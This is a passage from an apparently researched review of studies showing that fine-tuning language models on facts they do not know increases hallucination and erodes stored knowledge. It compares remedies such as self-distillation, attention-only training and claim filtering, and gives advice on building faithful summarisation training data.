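| Highly known | All correct | Not considered | 24 | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not considered | 23 | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | 17 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36 | Where is Benedict located? |

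An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a paraphrase was marked wrong. In a check of 100 answers that failed to match, 90 were wrong. The questions labelled unknown also seem to have been unknown to the model, since no fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2 per cent of the unknown test questions correctly.

### Errors rise as the model learns the new facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of equal size with different shares of facts the model didn't know, then fine-tuned the model on each for up to 50 passes. The people and places in the test questions did not appear in these sets, so the model had to answer from knowledge it already had. Its accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, and fell further with longer training.

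A larger share of unknown facts also means fewer known ones, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. The researchers therefore deleted the unknown facts from each training set and trained again. If they stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, deleting them made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the models trained without unknown facts were clearly more accurate.

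The timing matters because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly. At the peak it had learned most of the known examples but only a small part of the unknown ones. Across all the training sets and stages of training, a simple linear formula fitted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. With such a set, accuracy was 43.0 per cent when training stopped at the peak and 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

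Overall accuracy is low because a third of the test questions were unknown to the model from the start. The harm is easier to see on highly known questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on each group of facts separately and on a mixture in the natural proportions.

| Training facts | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
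|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes through unknown facts alone, the model got 44 per cent of the highly known questions wrong. Stopping early kept that figure to about 4 per cent. The natural mixture did little damage even after 50 passes, although more than a third of its questions were unknown. Developers usually fine-tune for only a few passes, so the worst results here come from unusually long training.

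Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of question that the training sets didn't include, compared with up to 14 on the kinds they did include. So learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

The model did best when trained on facts it knew imperfectly. Training on these maybe-known facts raised accuracy on other maybe-known questions to 69.9 per cent, compared with 60.1 per cent after training on highly known facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) also found that training on poorly stored facts does harm, but it recommends training on well-known facts, even when the test questions are about obscure ones.

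Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, the model answered 59 per cent of the test questions and got 62 per cent of those right. Its correct answers fell from 43 per cent of the whole test to 36, but its wrong answers fell from 57 per cent to 22. Accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 passes through the training data.

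### The same loss in newer models

Kaplan and colleagues, who include Gekhman, repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* with a sharper contrast between known and unknown facts. They trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds. Most of their results are for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model.

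Accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 per cent in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent throughout.

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly, ending with accuracy 11 to 12 points below that of versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more, by 18 to 19 points, on maybe-known questions, which test facts the models had known less firmly.

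Training only on highly known facts lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on weakly known questions from about 15 per cent before fine-tuning to 4 or 5 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easily recalled facts makes the model worse at retrieving weakly known ones.

### Training only some of the weights

Fine-tuning a model for a task or a style may not require teaching it any facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tried training only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

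| Weights trained | Unknown training facts | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, known facts only | Not in training | 99.9 | 95.8 |

The attention-only version learned to answer questions but learned almost none of the new facts, which seems to be why it kept its old knowledge. When the researchers trained only one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24 per cent of the new facts and scored 88 per cent on held-out facts, between the two extremes.

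The method may need adjusting for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues write that, for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all of the attention weights was not enough to prevent forgetting, so they had to train only one of the several weight matrices in each attention layer.

### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts but penalises it for changing its predictions too much along the way. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then trained on the full mixture with the loss

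$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\bigr)$$

The second term averages the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions over the training text. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 1. The temperature τ divides the models' raw scores before they become probabilities. The researchers set it to 0.5, and any value below 1 puts more weight on the tokens the models already favour.

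With this loss, the model still learned 93.4 per cent of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6 per cent under ordinary SFT. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8 per cent, about 2 points below the peak instead of 15.

The penalty applies to the training questions themselves, so it is surprising that the model can still learn new answers. A further experiment partly explains this. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. Evidently, the penalty needs to protect how the model ranks plausible answers, such as one country against another.

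Methods that limit how far the weights move were much less effective. The four tested left held-out accuracy between 80 and 83 per cent. LoRA, which Hegselmann and colleagues used for their patient letters, did best, but a hospital that fine-tunes with it should expect only modest protection.

### Does it happen with ordinary training data?

Real instruction data mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker and colleagues broke about 3,500 crowd-written answers into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one that depended on knowledge. It could recall 79 per cent of them, so about a fifth were beyond it. (They then rewrote the answers to fit the model's knowledge, which the next section covers.)

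Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 15,000 instruction examples from Alpaca and tested it on 229 closed-book questions about facts it had known well.

| Training | Correct at the end (%) | Change from the start (points) | Answers preferred to the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | – | 38.8 |
| Standard SFT | 79.5 | −2.6 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | +3.1 | 52.3 |
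| Attention only | 86.0 | +4.3 | 47.2 |

The paper emphasises that standard SFT ended 7.4 points below its peak of 86.9 per cent, which it reached after three of the five passes. But it finished only 2.6 points below the model's starting accuracy, a difference of about six questions that could easily be chance. Picking the highest point on a noisy curve also exaggerates any later fall. These results are reasonable evidence that stopping earlier or using either remedy would have improved accuracy, but only weak evidence that ordinary instruction tuning reduces a model's factual knowledge.

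### Guessing, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the loss.

One possible explanation is learned guessing. SFT rewards the model for answering every training question, even those it can't know the answer to, so it may learn to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the right one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues saw this in their models, which answered unfamiliar questions by copying the mix of answers given to unfamiliar questions in training.

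Another is that a network of a given size can store only a limited number of facts, so new ones might displace old ones once it is nearly full.

The third is interference. A network represents similar things in similar ways, so changing its weights to store a fact about one town may also change its answers about other towns.

To tell these apart, the researchers taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups used the same kinds of questions and countries, and the model learned all the invented facts every time.

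With a million invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points when the invented places had name-like identifiers and by no more than 4 when they had random ones. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented or random labels hardly changed the losses, which were 38 to 41 points for name-like identifiers and 4 for random ones.

A million random facts should take up at least as much room as a million name-like ones, yet they displaced very little. This is strong evidence against limited capacity as the explanation.

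A graded version, with 10,000 facts in each set, supports interference. The researchers replaced one or two tokens of each name-like identifier with random ones, and measured how similar the original model's internal representations of the identifiers were to those of real cities. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.)

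| Identifier | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The evidence against guessing as the explanation is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues argue that both kinds of identifier gave the model the same practice in answering questions whose answers it could not know, so guessing should have spread equally. But a model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from the name of a town. It could learn to guess only for such strings, and the habit would spread more to real places when the identifiers looked more like names.

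Kang, Wallace and colleagues' results give a better reason to doubt that guessing explains the loss. Their models guessed on unfamiliar questions but still favoured the right answer on familiar ones, whereas the models in this experiment lost facts they had known well. The experiment didn't test questions the models could never answer, so guessing may still explain why fine-tuned models invent answers to those.

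### How one fact can disturb another

Kaplan and colleagues also give a simple mathematical account of interference. They treat the model's stored facts as one table of weights that links a vector *k* for each subject to a vector *u* for its answer:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{\text{answer}(x)}\, k_x^{\top}$$

To answer a question about subject *x*, the model computes a score *u*_yᵀ*Wk*_x for every possible answer *y* and picks the highest. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

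$$\delta = \eta\,\bigl\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u_j \bigr\rangle\,\bigl\langle k_j,\; k_h \bigr\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū_j is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction for the new subject. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar vectors. If the overlap were zero, Milan's scores wouldn't change. A fact is lost when enough of these small pushes lift a wrong answer above the right one, so facts that the model held with a narrow margin go first. That fits the larger losses on maybe-known questions.

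However, the account has trouble predicting how much forgetting occurs. It predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. If the measured similarities are the overlaps, this product is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000, for a million random identifiers. For ten thousand name-like ones, it is at most 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The random set should then have done more damage, but it caused a drop of 4 points, while the name-like set caused a drop of 10. Perhaps all the representations share a component that raises the measured similarities without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative, and it correctly ranks the four kinds of identifier when the number of facts is the same.

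### When the old facts go first

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a much smaller model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

Early stopping would help little in that case. The contrast with PaLM 2-S and Qwen may come from the training data, because Zucchet and colleagues' basic experiment used only new people, while the mixed training sets in the other studies kept training the model on known facts. Nearly everything Zucchet and colleagues' model had learned was also about the same kind of subject, which would make interference worse. Adding old biographies to the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss but didn't prevent the initial fall.

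Fine-tuning on people who had appeared in the model's original training did not cause a collapse. The model's accuracy on those who had appeared only rarely rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70. Partly learned facts were useful training material, as were the maybe-known facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

Zucchet and colleagues also asked which part of the network was responsible. The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a tiny network without attention layers showed the same collapse. They conclude that learning new facts mainly corrupts the facts already stored in the feed-forward layers.

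### Which kinds of question suffer most

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the damage spreads between kinds of facts and tasks. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further pre-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on facts about 2,000 of these people, and kept 1,000 of the 2,000 for testing. They then fine-tuned one version of the model on known facts of all four kinds. For each of four other versions, they replaced all the facts of one kind with facts about people who were not in the pre-training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on questions about people who were in that data, and on real-world questions.

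| Kind of fact replaced | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Subject | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

In every case, accuracy on the kind of fact that had been replaced fell by more than half. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points on the other kinds of invented fact and 3.5 points on the real-world questions. It probably fell less on the other invented facts because training still included known examples of them. These drops occurred within three passes over the training data, which is a far more typical length than 50.

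Known examples of the same kind did a lot to protect accuracy. When the researchers replaced only some of the facts of one kind with unknown ones, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts were in the majority. When they removed the remaining known facts of that kind, even a few unknown ones severely reduced accuracy. Some of that drop may reflect the lack of known examples to train on. Training a version without any questions of that kind would show how much.

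They also trained the model on tasks that use a fact in a short chain of reasoning, such as whether someone's birth year is an odd number. Replacing the facts in one of the twelve tasks with unknown ones lowered accuracy on that task by 6.5 to 58.6 points and barely changed accuracy on the other reasoning tasks. The effects on simple questions were erratic. Accuracy on questions about what people studied ranged from 15.7 to 35.5 per cent across the twelve versions, compared with 29.7 per cent with known facts only, so any single result is weak evidence.

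The damage spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. For example, the question "Is the birth year even?" uses nearly the same words as the original question. Tasks reworded in this way lost 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.7 for tasks that kept the original meaning but used quite different words. This resembles the result for name-like places, except that here the questions are similar instead of the subjects.

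### Is attention to blame?

Dang and colleagues blame attention more than Zucchet and colleagues do. After their model was trained on unknown facts, its attention to the person's name was weaker when it began to answer, and accuracy fell along with attention. A penalty for changing the attention layers' outputs reduced the damage, but it also slightly lowered accuracy when all the facts were known. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* describes a similar process, in which training on little-known facts strengthens shortcuts that override what the model has memorised.

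In the freezing experiment, training only the feed-forward layers caused the same loss as training everything, which suggests that the loss doesn't require changes to the attention weights. The attention patterns could still have shifted, because each attention layer takes its input from the layers before it. Changes in stored facts and changes in attention may therefore both contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and the data.

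Some of the lost knowledge is recoverable. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first, then on known facts, which made up the last 20 per cent of the training data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts and was much higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. Accuracy improved even on kinds of fact that the final batch did not cover, so the model had apparently kept those facts but stopped retrieving them reliably. This is a simple remedy for a developer who can't check every training answer.

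### None of the tests supplied a source

All of these studies tested models without giving them a source text. Gekhman and colleagues say they studied factuality, not faithfulness to a supplied text. Kaplan and colleagues used closed-book questions even after training on Alpaca, and Zucchet and colleagues had their model complete biographies from memory. Dang and colleagues used reasoning tasks that began with a fact the model had to recall. Becker and colleagues tested longer answers, including biographies of real people.

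The results therefore don't show that training on new facts makes summaries less faithful. A model that no longer gives the right country for Milan can still copy the country's name from an article. It might rely more on the article, though nobody tested that here.

They also don't show that grounded examples are dangerous, since Ren and colleagues' results with passages suggest that a model can read a new fact in its prompt instead of memorising it.

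The danger is greater when target summaries contain details that the notes lack. A dose that the doctor added from memory is in neither the prompt nor the model's weights, so it is an unknown fact like those in the experiments. Anonymised notes have no patient's name to attach the dose to, so memorising it may mean linking it to "furosemide" or "heart failure", which the model has already learned a good deal about. If the interference account is right, that existing knowledge is most at risk, and removing the added details would protect it as well as the model's summaries.

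Wu and colleagues' training on general instructions and Li and Liu's financial fine-tuning both made summaries worse, but neither study separated facts the model knew from facts it didn't. A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on closed-book questions whose answers it already knew and another copy on questions whose answers it didn't, then count the fabrications in their summaries of the same documents.

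## How can training answers be kept within what the model has read or knows?

A true, well-sourced training answer can still teach a model to fabricate if the source is missing from the training prompt. Developers can guard against this by checking each claim against the prompt, or against what the model can recall if the prompt doesn't supply it. Deleting unsupported claims from training targets has made summaries more faithful. Researchers have tested the recall-based methods only on closed-book requests, where the models' answers contained fewer false claims but also much less information.

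### Good answers with the source taken away

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make Llama 2 7B more accurate by training it on better biographies. The untuned model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, then ten more of each with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. In a test on 183 other people, 55.4 per cent of the model's facts were correct with passages, compared with 39.1 per cent without.

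The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The training prompts only asked for a biography of a named person, so neither copy saw the passages. They also tried preference training, once with pairs of biographies written from memory and ranked by accuracy, and once with the passage-based biographies preferred to those from memory. All the models in this table wrote their test biographies without passages:

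| Training | Facts correct (%) | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT, written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT, written from passages | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training, both from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| Preference training, passages preferred to memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate biographies made the model less accurate. The difference after SFT is only 2.2 points, which is weak evidence by itself, but the last row is stronger evidence. That model had learned to write with as much detail as someone consulting Wikipedia. It stated about 48 facts per biography, up from 36 before training, and the increase consisted entirely of errors.

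The training answer "Maja Jager is a Danish archer, born in December 1991" is grounded if the prompt includes her Wikipedia entry, and the model can lower its loss by copying the nationality, sport and date. Without the entry, the same sentence may state facts the model doesn't know. When Becker and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B about Jager, it described a Swedish singer who had won "The Voice". Training that model on the correct sentence without a source would reward it for supplying birth dates for people it knows nothing about, and could disrupt what it already knew.

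Lin and colleagues did not train a copy of the model with the passages left in the prompt, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing them. Ren and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a multiple-choice experiment, and found higher accuracy when the training prompts included the passages.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect with human-written answers so specialised that a model would normally need retrieved documents to write them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of this data, from a tenth of the answers to all of them. The share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 56.5 per cent with the smallest set to 50.2 per cent with the largest. When the researchers removed the claims the model was unsure of from the answers,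 accuracy rose with the amount of data, so more training doesn't explain the fall. They trained for only three passes, so keeping training short does not fully prevent the problem.

### Sources that are cut short or only partly attached

A developer can also remove part of a source by accident, because training programs usually limit the length of each example. Becker and colleagues used a limit of 1,024 tokens, whereas the notes in Adams and colleagues' hospital data averaged about 7,500. If a program drops the end of the notes, a target that was faithful to the complete notes may contain claims that the remaining text doesn't support.

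*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) found that splitting documents during pre-training made models worse at following their context and more prone to hallucinate, and that keeping documents whole reduced hallucination. The method could also apply to fine-tuning, but the experiments did not test this.

When the model sees only part of a source, the training target can be cut to match that part. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* (2022) describes a system that had to write notes during a consultation. Its developers matched sentences in the finished notes to sentences in the transcript, and used the matches to build training pairs from successive parts of each consultation. They also removed diagnoses and treatment advice from the targets because they did not want the system to produce either.

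In other cases, the missing information is in a different document. *Is artificial intelligence capable of generating hospital discharge summaries from inpatient records?* (Ando, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) traced the contents of discharge summaries from Japanese hospitals and found that 39 per cent of the information came from outside the records of the stay. Of that, 43 per cent came from the patient's earlier records, 18 per cent from referral documents and 11 per cent from no document at all. Adding the earlier records and referrals to the prompt could therefore provide a source for about another quarter of a typical summary, though about 4 per cent of the summary would still have no written source.

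Dua and colleagues found much less support in patients' earlier notes than Ando and colleagues did, partly because Dua's checker was stricter. Ando's team accepted information that a medical professional could easily infer.

Notes written from recorded consultations have the same problem. *Personalized Clinical Note Generation from Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2024) used 24,688 recordings with notes completed by human scribes. The notes could include test results nobody had mentioned aloud, and some of their content came from the patient's electronic record.

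Attaching a source that supports only part of the answer may be worse than attaching none. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) investigated why ClimateGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model for questions about climate change, made so little use of the passages it retrieved. The people who wrote the answers in one part of its training data had supplied only web addresses. A program then picked the passages that looked most relevant and mixed in unrelated ones. The chosen passages supported 43 per cent of the claims in these answers. In a smaller set written by experts, the figure was 52 per cent, because the experts had attached passages only for the most important claims.

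The researchers repeated the fine-tuning without the examples that had passages attached, which were about 4 per cent of the data. The share of supported claims in the model's answers rose from 30 to 57 per cent. Removing another 8,503 open-ended answers that had no source raised it only to 58 per cent. The badly matched passages probably taught the model that it could ignore the text it was given, which examples without a passage can't teach.

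Thulke and colleagues' training data also included 1,160 tasks such as summarising a supplied text, with 90 per cent of the claims in the answers supported. When they left these out as well, the share of supported claims fell from 57 to 49 per cent on a test of open-ended questions with retrieved passages. A small number of faithful examples therefore seems to have improved faithfulness on a different task.

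GPT-4o judged the claims in this study, without a systematic human check. A second automatic checker also showed an improvement, with completely faithful answers rising from 6 to 34 per cent. ClimateGPT was still less faithful than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary assistant that scored 67 per cent when told to rely on the passages.

### Which facts may an answer contain?

Becker and colleagues call their approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. For a prompt *P* and a training answer *R*, they list the claims *C*(*R* | *P*) that the model would have to supply itself, leaving out any that the prompt already provides. The example is acceptable if

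$$C(R \mid P) \subseteq K(M_{\text{base}})$$

where *K*(*M*_base) is what the base model knows. The list includes knowledge that the answer relies on without stating it, such as how many lines a haiku has.

The facts in a faithful summary are all in the prompt, so the model only needs to know how such summaries are written. If the doctor who wrote the summary added a dose from memory, the summary goes beyond what the model has read or knows.

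However, the condition allows some fabrications. If the model knows that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, a summary may include that date even when the news item doesn't. This is harmless for factuality, which was Becker and colleagues' concern. To train a faithful summariser, developers need a stricter rule that requires the prompt to support every fact the target states about its subject.

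### Four ways to fit answers to the model

Becker and colleagues compared four methods, two of them their own, for answers that do depend on stored knowledge.

FLAME uses a classifier to identify requests that call for factual knowledge, then replaces the human answers to those requests with answers written by the base model. Other requests, including summarisation, keep their human answers. When Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 70B, errors per biography fell from 26.8 with SFT on human answers to 19.5, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9.

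To filter human answers by confidence, Wu, Ni and colleagues scored each claim's uncertainty from the model's token probabilities, removed the most uncertain quarter, and had GPT-4o join the remaining claims into a new answer. Training on these answers made the model more truthful but less helpful. They also tried leaving the answers intact and adding a list of uncertain claims at the end, but the lists the trained models wrote were barely better than chance at identifying false claims.

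In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes an answer and then expands it. A program then checks each claim against Wikipedia, and another model writes a new answer from the supported claims. If too few claims are supported, the training answer becomes a refusal.

Recall Rewrite starts with the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall its claims. For each claim, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim stays if at least two questions produce an answer that states it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. A rewriter deletes the claims that fail, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

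One training answer, for example, said that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the figure, although it was correct. Across the training set, the average answer shrank from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 of the 3,467 answers became refusals.

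### More accurate, or just quieter?

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data. They then asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The share of claims counted as supported excludes refusals and claims the checker could not confirm or refute.

| Training | Biographies: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share (%) | Other subjects: refusals | Supported claims | Supported share (%) |
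|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0 |
| Confidence filtering | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies by 20 percentage points, but it also made the model refuse half the requests and halved the number of supported claims. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true claims and 15.6 false ones, which is already 49 per cent true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or 56 per cent true. So about 12 of the 20 points came from declining harder requests, and 8 from writing more accurately about the same people.

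Most of the Recall Rewrite model's refusals were sensible. It refused 248 prompts that the standard SFT model answered, and in 224 of those cases, fewer than 40 per cent of the standard SFT model's claims were true. But it also refused to describe Lovenox, a common drug against blood clots, about which the standard SFT model had made 21 correct claims and no false ones. In a separate test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 requests, many of them for jokes or poems.

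Confidence filtering looks like the better trade-off for someone who wants answers. The percentages imply about 6,100 false claims in its biographies, compared with 9,000 after standard SFT, and it kept almost all the supported claims. Recall Rewrite cut false claims to about 2,000, which may suit a user for whom a wrong answer is much worse than none.

FLAME did not beat standard SFT on either test. Becker and colleagues point out that a base model's own answers can be false and that training on them may reinforce the errors. This could explain why FLAME worked for Lin and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, which contains far more factual knowledge than a 4-billion-parameter one. FLAME also has a preference-training stage, which this comparison left out.

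To test whether the known claims themselves mattered, Becker and colleagues varied their share while keeping the number of answers and the number of refusals (302) in the training data fixed. When the training answers contained only known claims, 51.8 per cent of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, and it refused 214 requests. When they contained only unknown claims (apart from those that needed no stored knowledge), 39.1 per cent were supported, and the model refused 4 requests. Evidently, a model learns to refuse when it doesn't know something only if the other training answers don't show it guessing.

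The official Qwen 3 4B assistant did better on biographies than all of these versions, with 60.5 per cent of its claims supported and 6,100 supported claims in total, despite 243 refusals. It had much more training of other kinds, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods. But the experiments started from base models, so the result suggests that a developer who already has a good assistant should check whether knowledge-aligned SFT improves it.

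### Building a training set for summaries

Becker and colleagues did not test summarisation, but checking answers claim by claim also works for summaries. The developer first fixes the prompt as the model will see it in use, with the same documents and length limit, and splits each target into claims. What to do with a claim depends on where its support is:

| Where the support is | What to do | Tested on summarisation? |
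|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Keep the claim | Yes |
| In another document that will be available in use | Add the document to the prompt | No |
| In a document that won't be available, or nowhere | Delete the claim, or replace it with one the source supports | Yes |
| Nowhere, but the reader will look for it | Write that the source does not give it | No |
| The request comes without a source | Keep what the model can recall and cut the rest | No, only on closed-book requests |

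The evidence for deleting or replacing claims comes from the news and hospital experiments, such as those by Flores and Cohan and by Hegselmann and colleagues. This evidence mostly applies to developers who already plan to fine-tune. Someone should also read the trimmed answers. In one of Becker and colleagues' examples, the rewriter deleted a song's title but left a question about "the song".

Adding documents to the input would keep more of the original target. Thulke and colleagues suggest searching for a passage to support each claim, and having a language model write one if the search fails. For a hospital, earlier records and referral letters are the obvious places to search. Generated passages are riskier because they may state the answer far more plainly than real notes do, which would give the model being trained little practice at finding it.

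Many training sets also include general requests without a source, to keep the model useful for other tasks. Confidence filtering is a reasonable first choice for these. The Alpaca experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* suggests that self-distillation offers some protection if facts the model doesn't know remain after filtering.

Teaching the model to say when the source lacks a detail is the least tested step. If a target summary omits the furosemide dose, the next doctor can't tell whether the notes lacked it or the summariser missed it. Writing "Continue furosemide (dose not given in the notes)" makes clear that the notes lacked it. None of the summarisation experiments described so far trained a model on targets like this.

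The closest evidence comes from *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025), which trained models to stop at the limit of their ability. In tasks such as mathematics, the training answers ended at the first error with "Unsure from here". In biographies, the method removed the false claims. With the strictest setting, the share of correct statements by Llama 3 70B rose from 51 to 87 per cent, but its answers were about half as complete. Randomly cutting answers to a similar length gave a worse balance of correctness and completeness, so brevity alone does not explain the benefit.

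Such training can also teach a model to claim ignorance even when the prompt gives enough information to answer. One prompt in Becker and colleagues' data says that all pizzas are food and that the user has eaten no food today, then asks whether the user has eaten any pizza. The rewriter replaced the correct answer, "No", with a refusal. A summariser trained on mistakes like this could report a dose as missing when it is in the notes.

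Matched pairs of training examples should reduce that risk. A developer can take notes that give a dose, with a target that repeats it, then delete the dose from a copy of the notes and pair that copy with a target that marks it as missing. The notes are otherwise identical, so the model has to base its answer on whether they contain the dose. Developers can then test the model on similar pairs made from new patients' notes, counting both invented doses and doses wrongly reported as missing.
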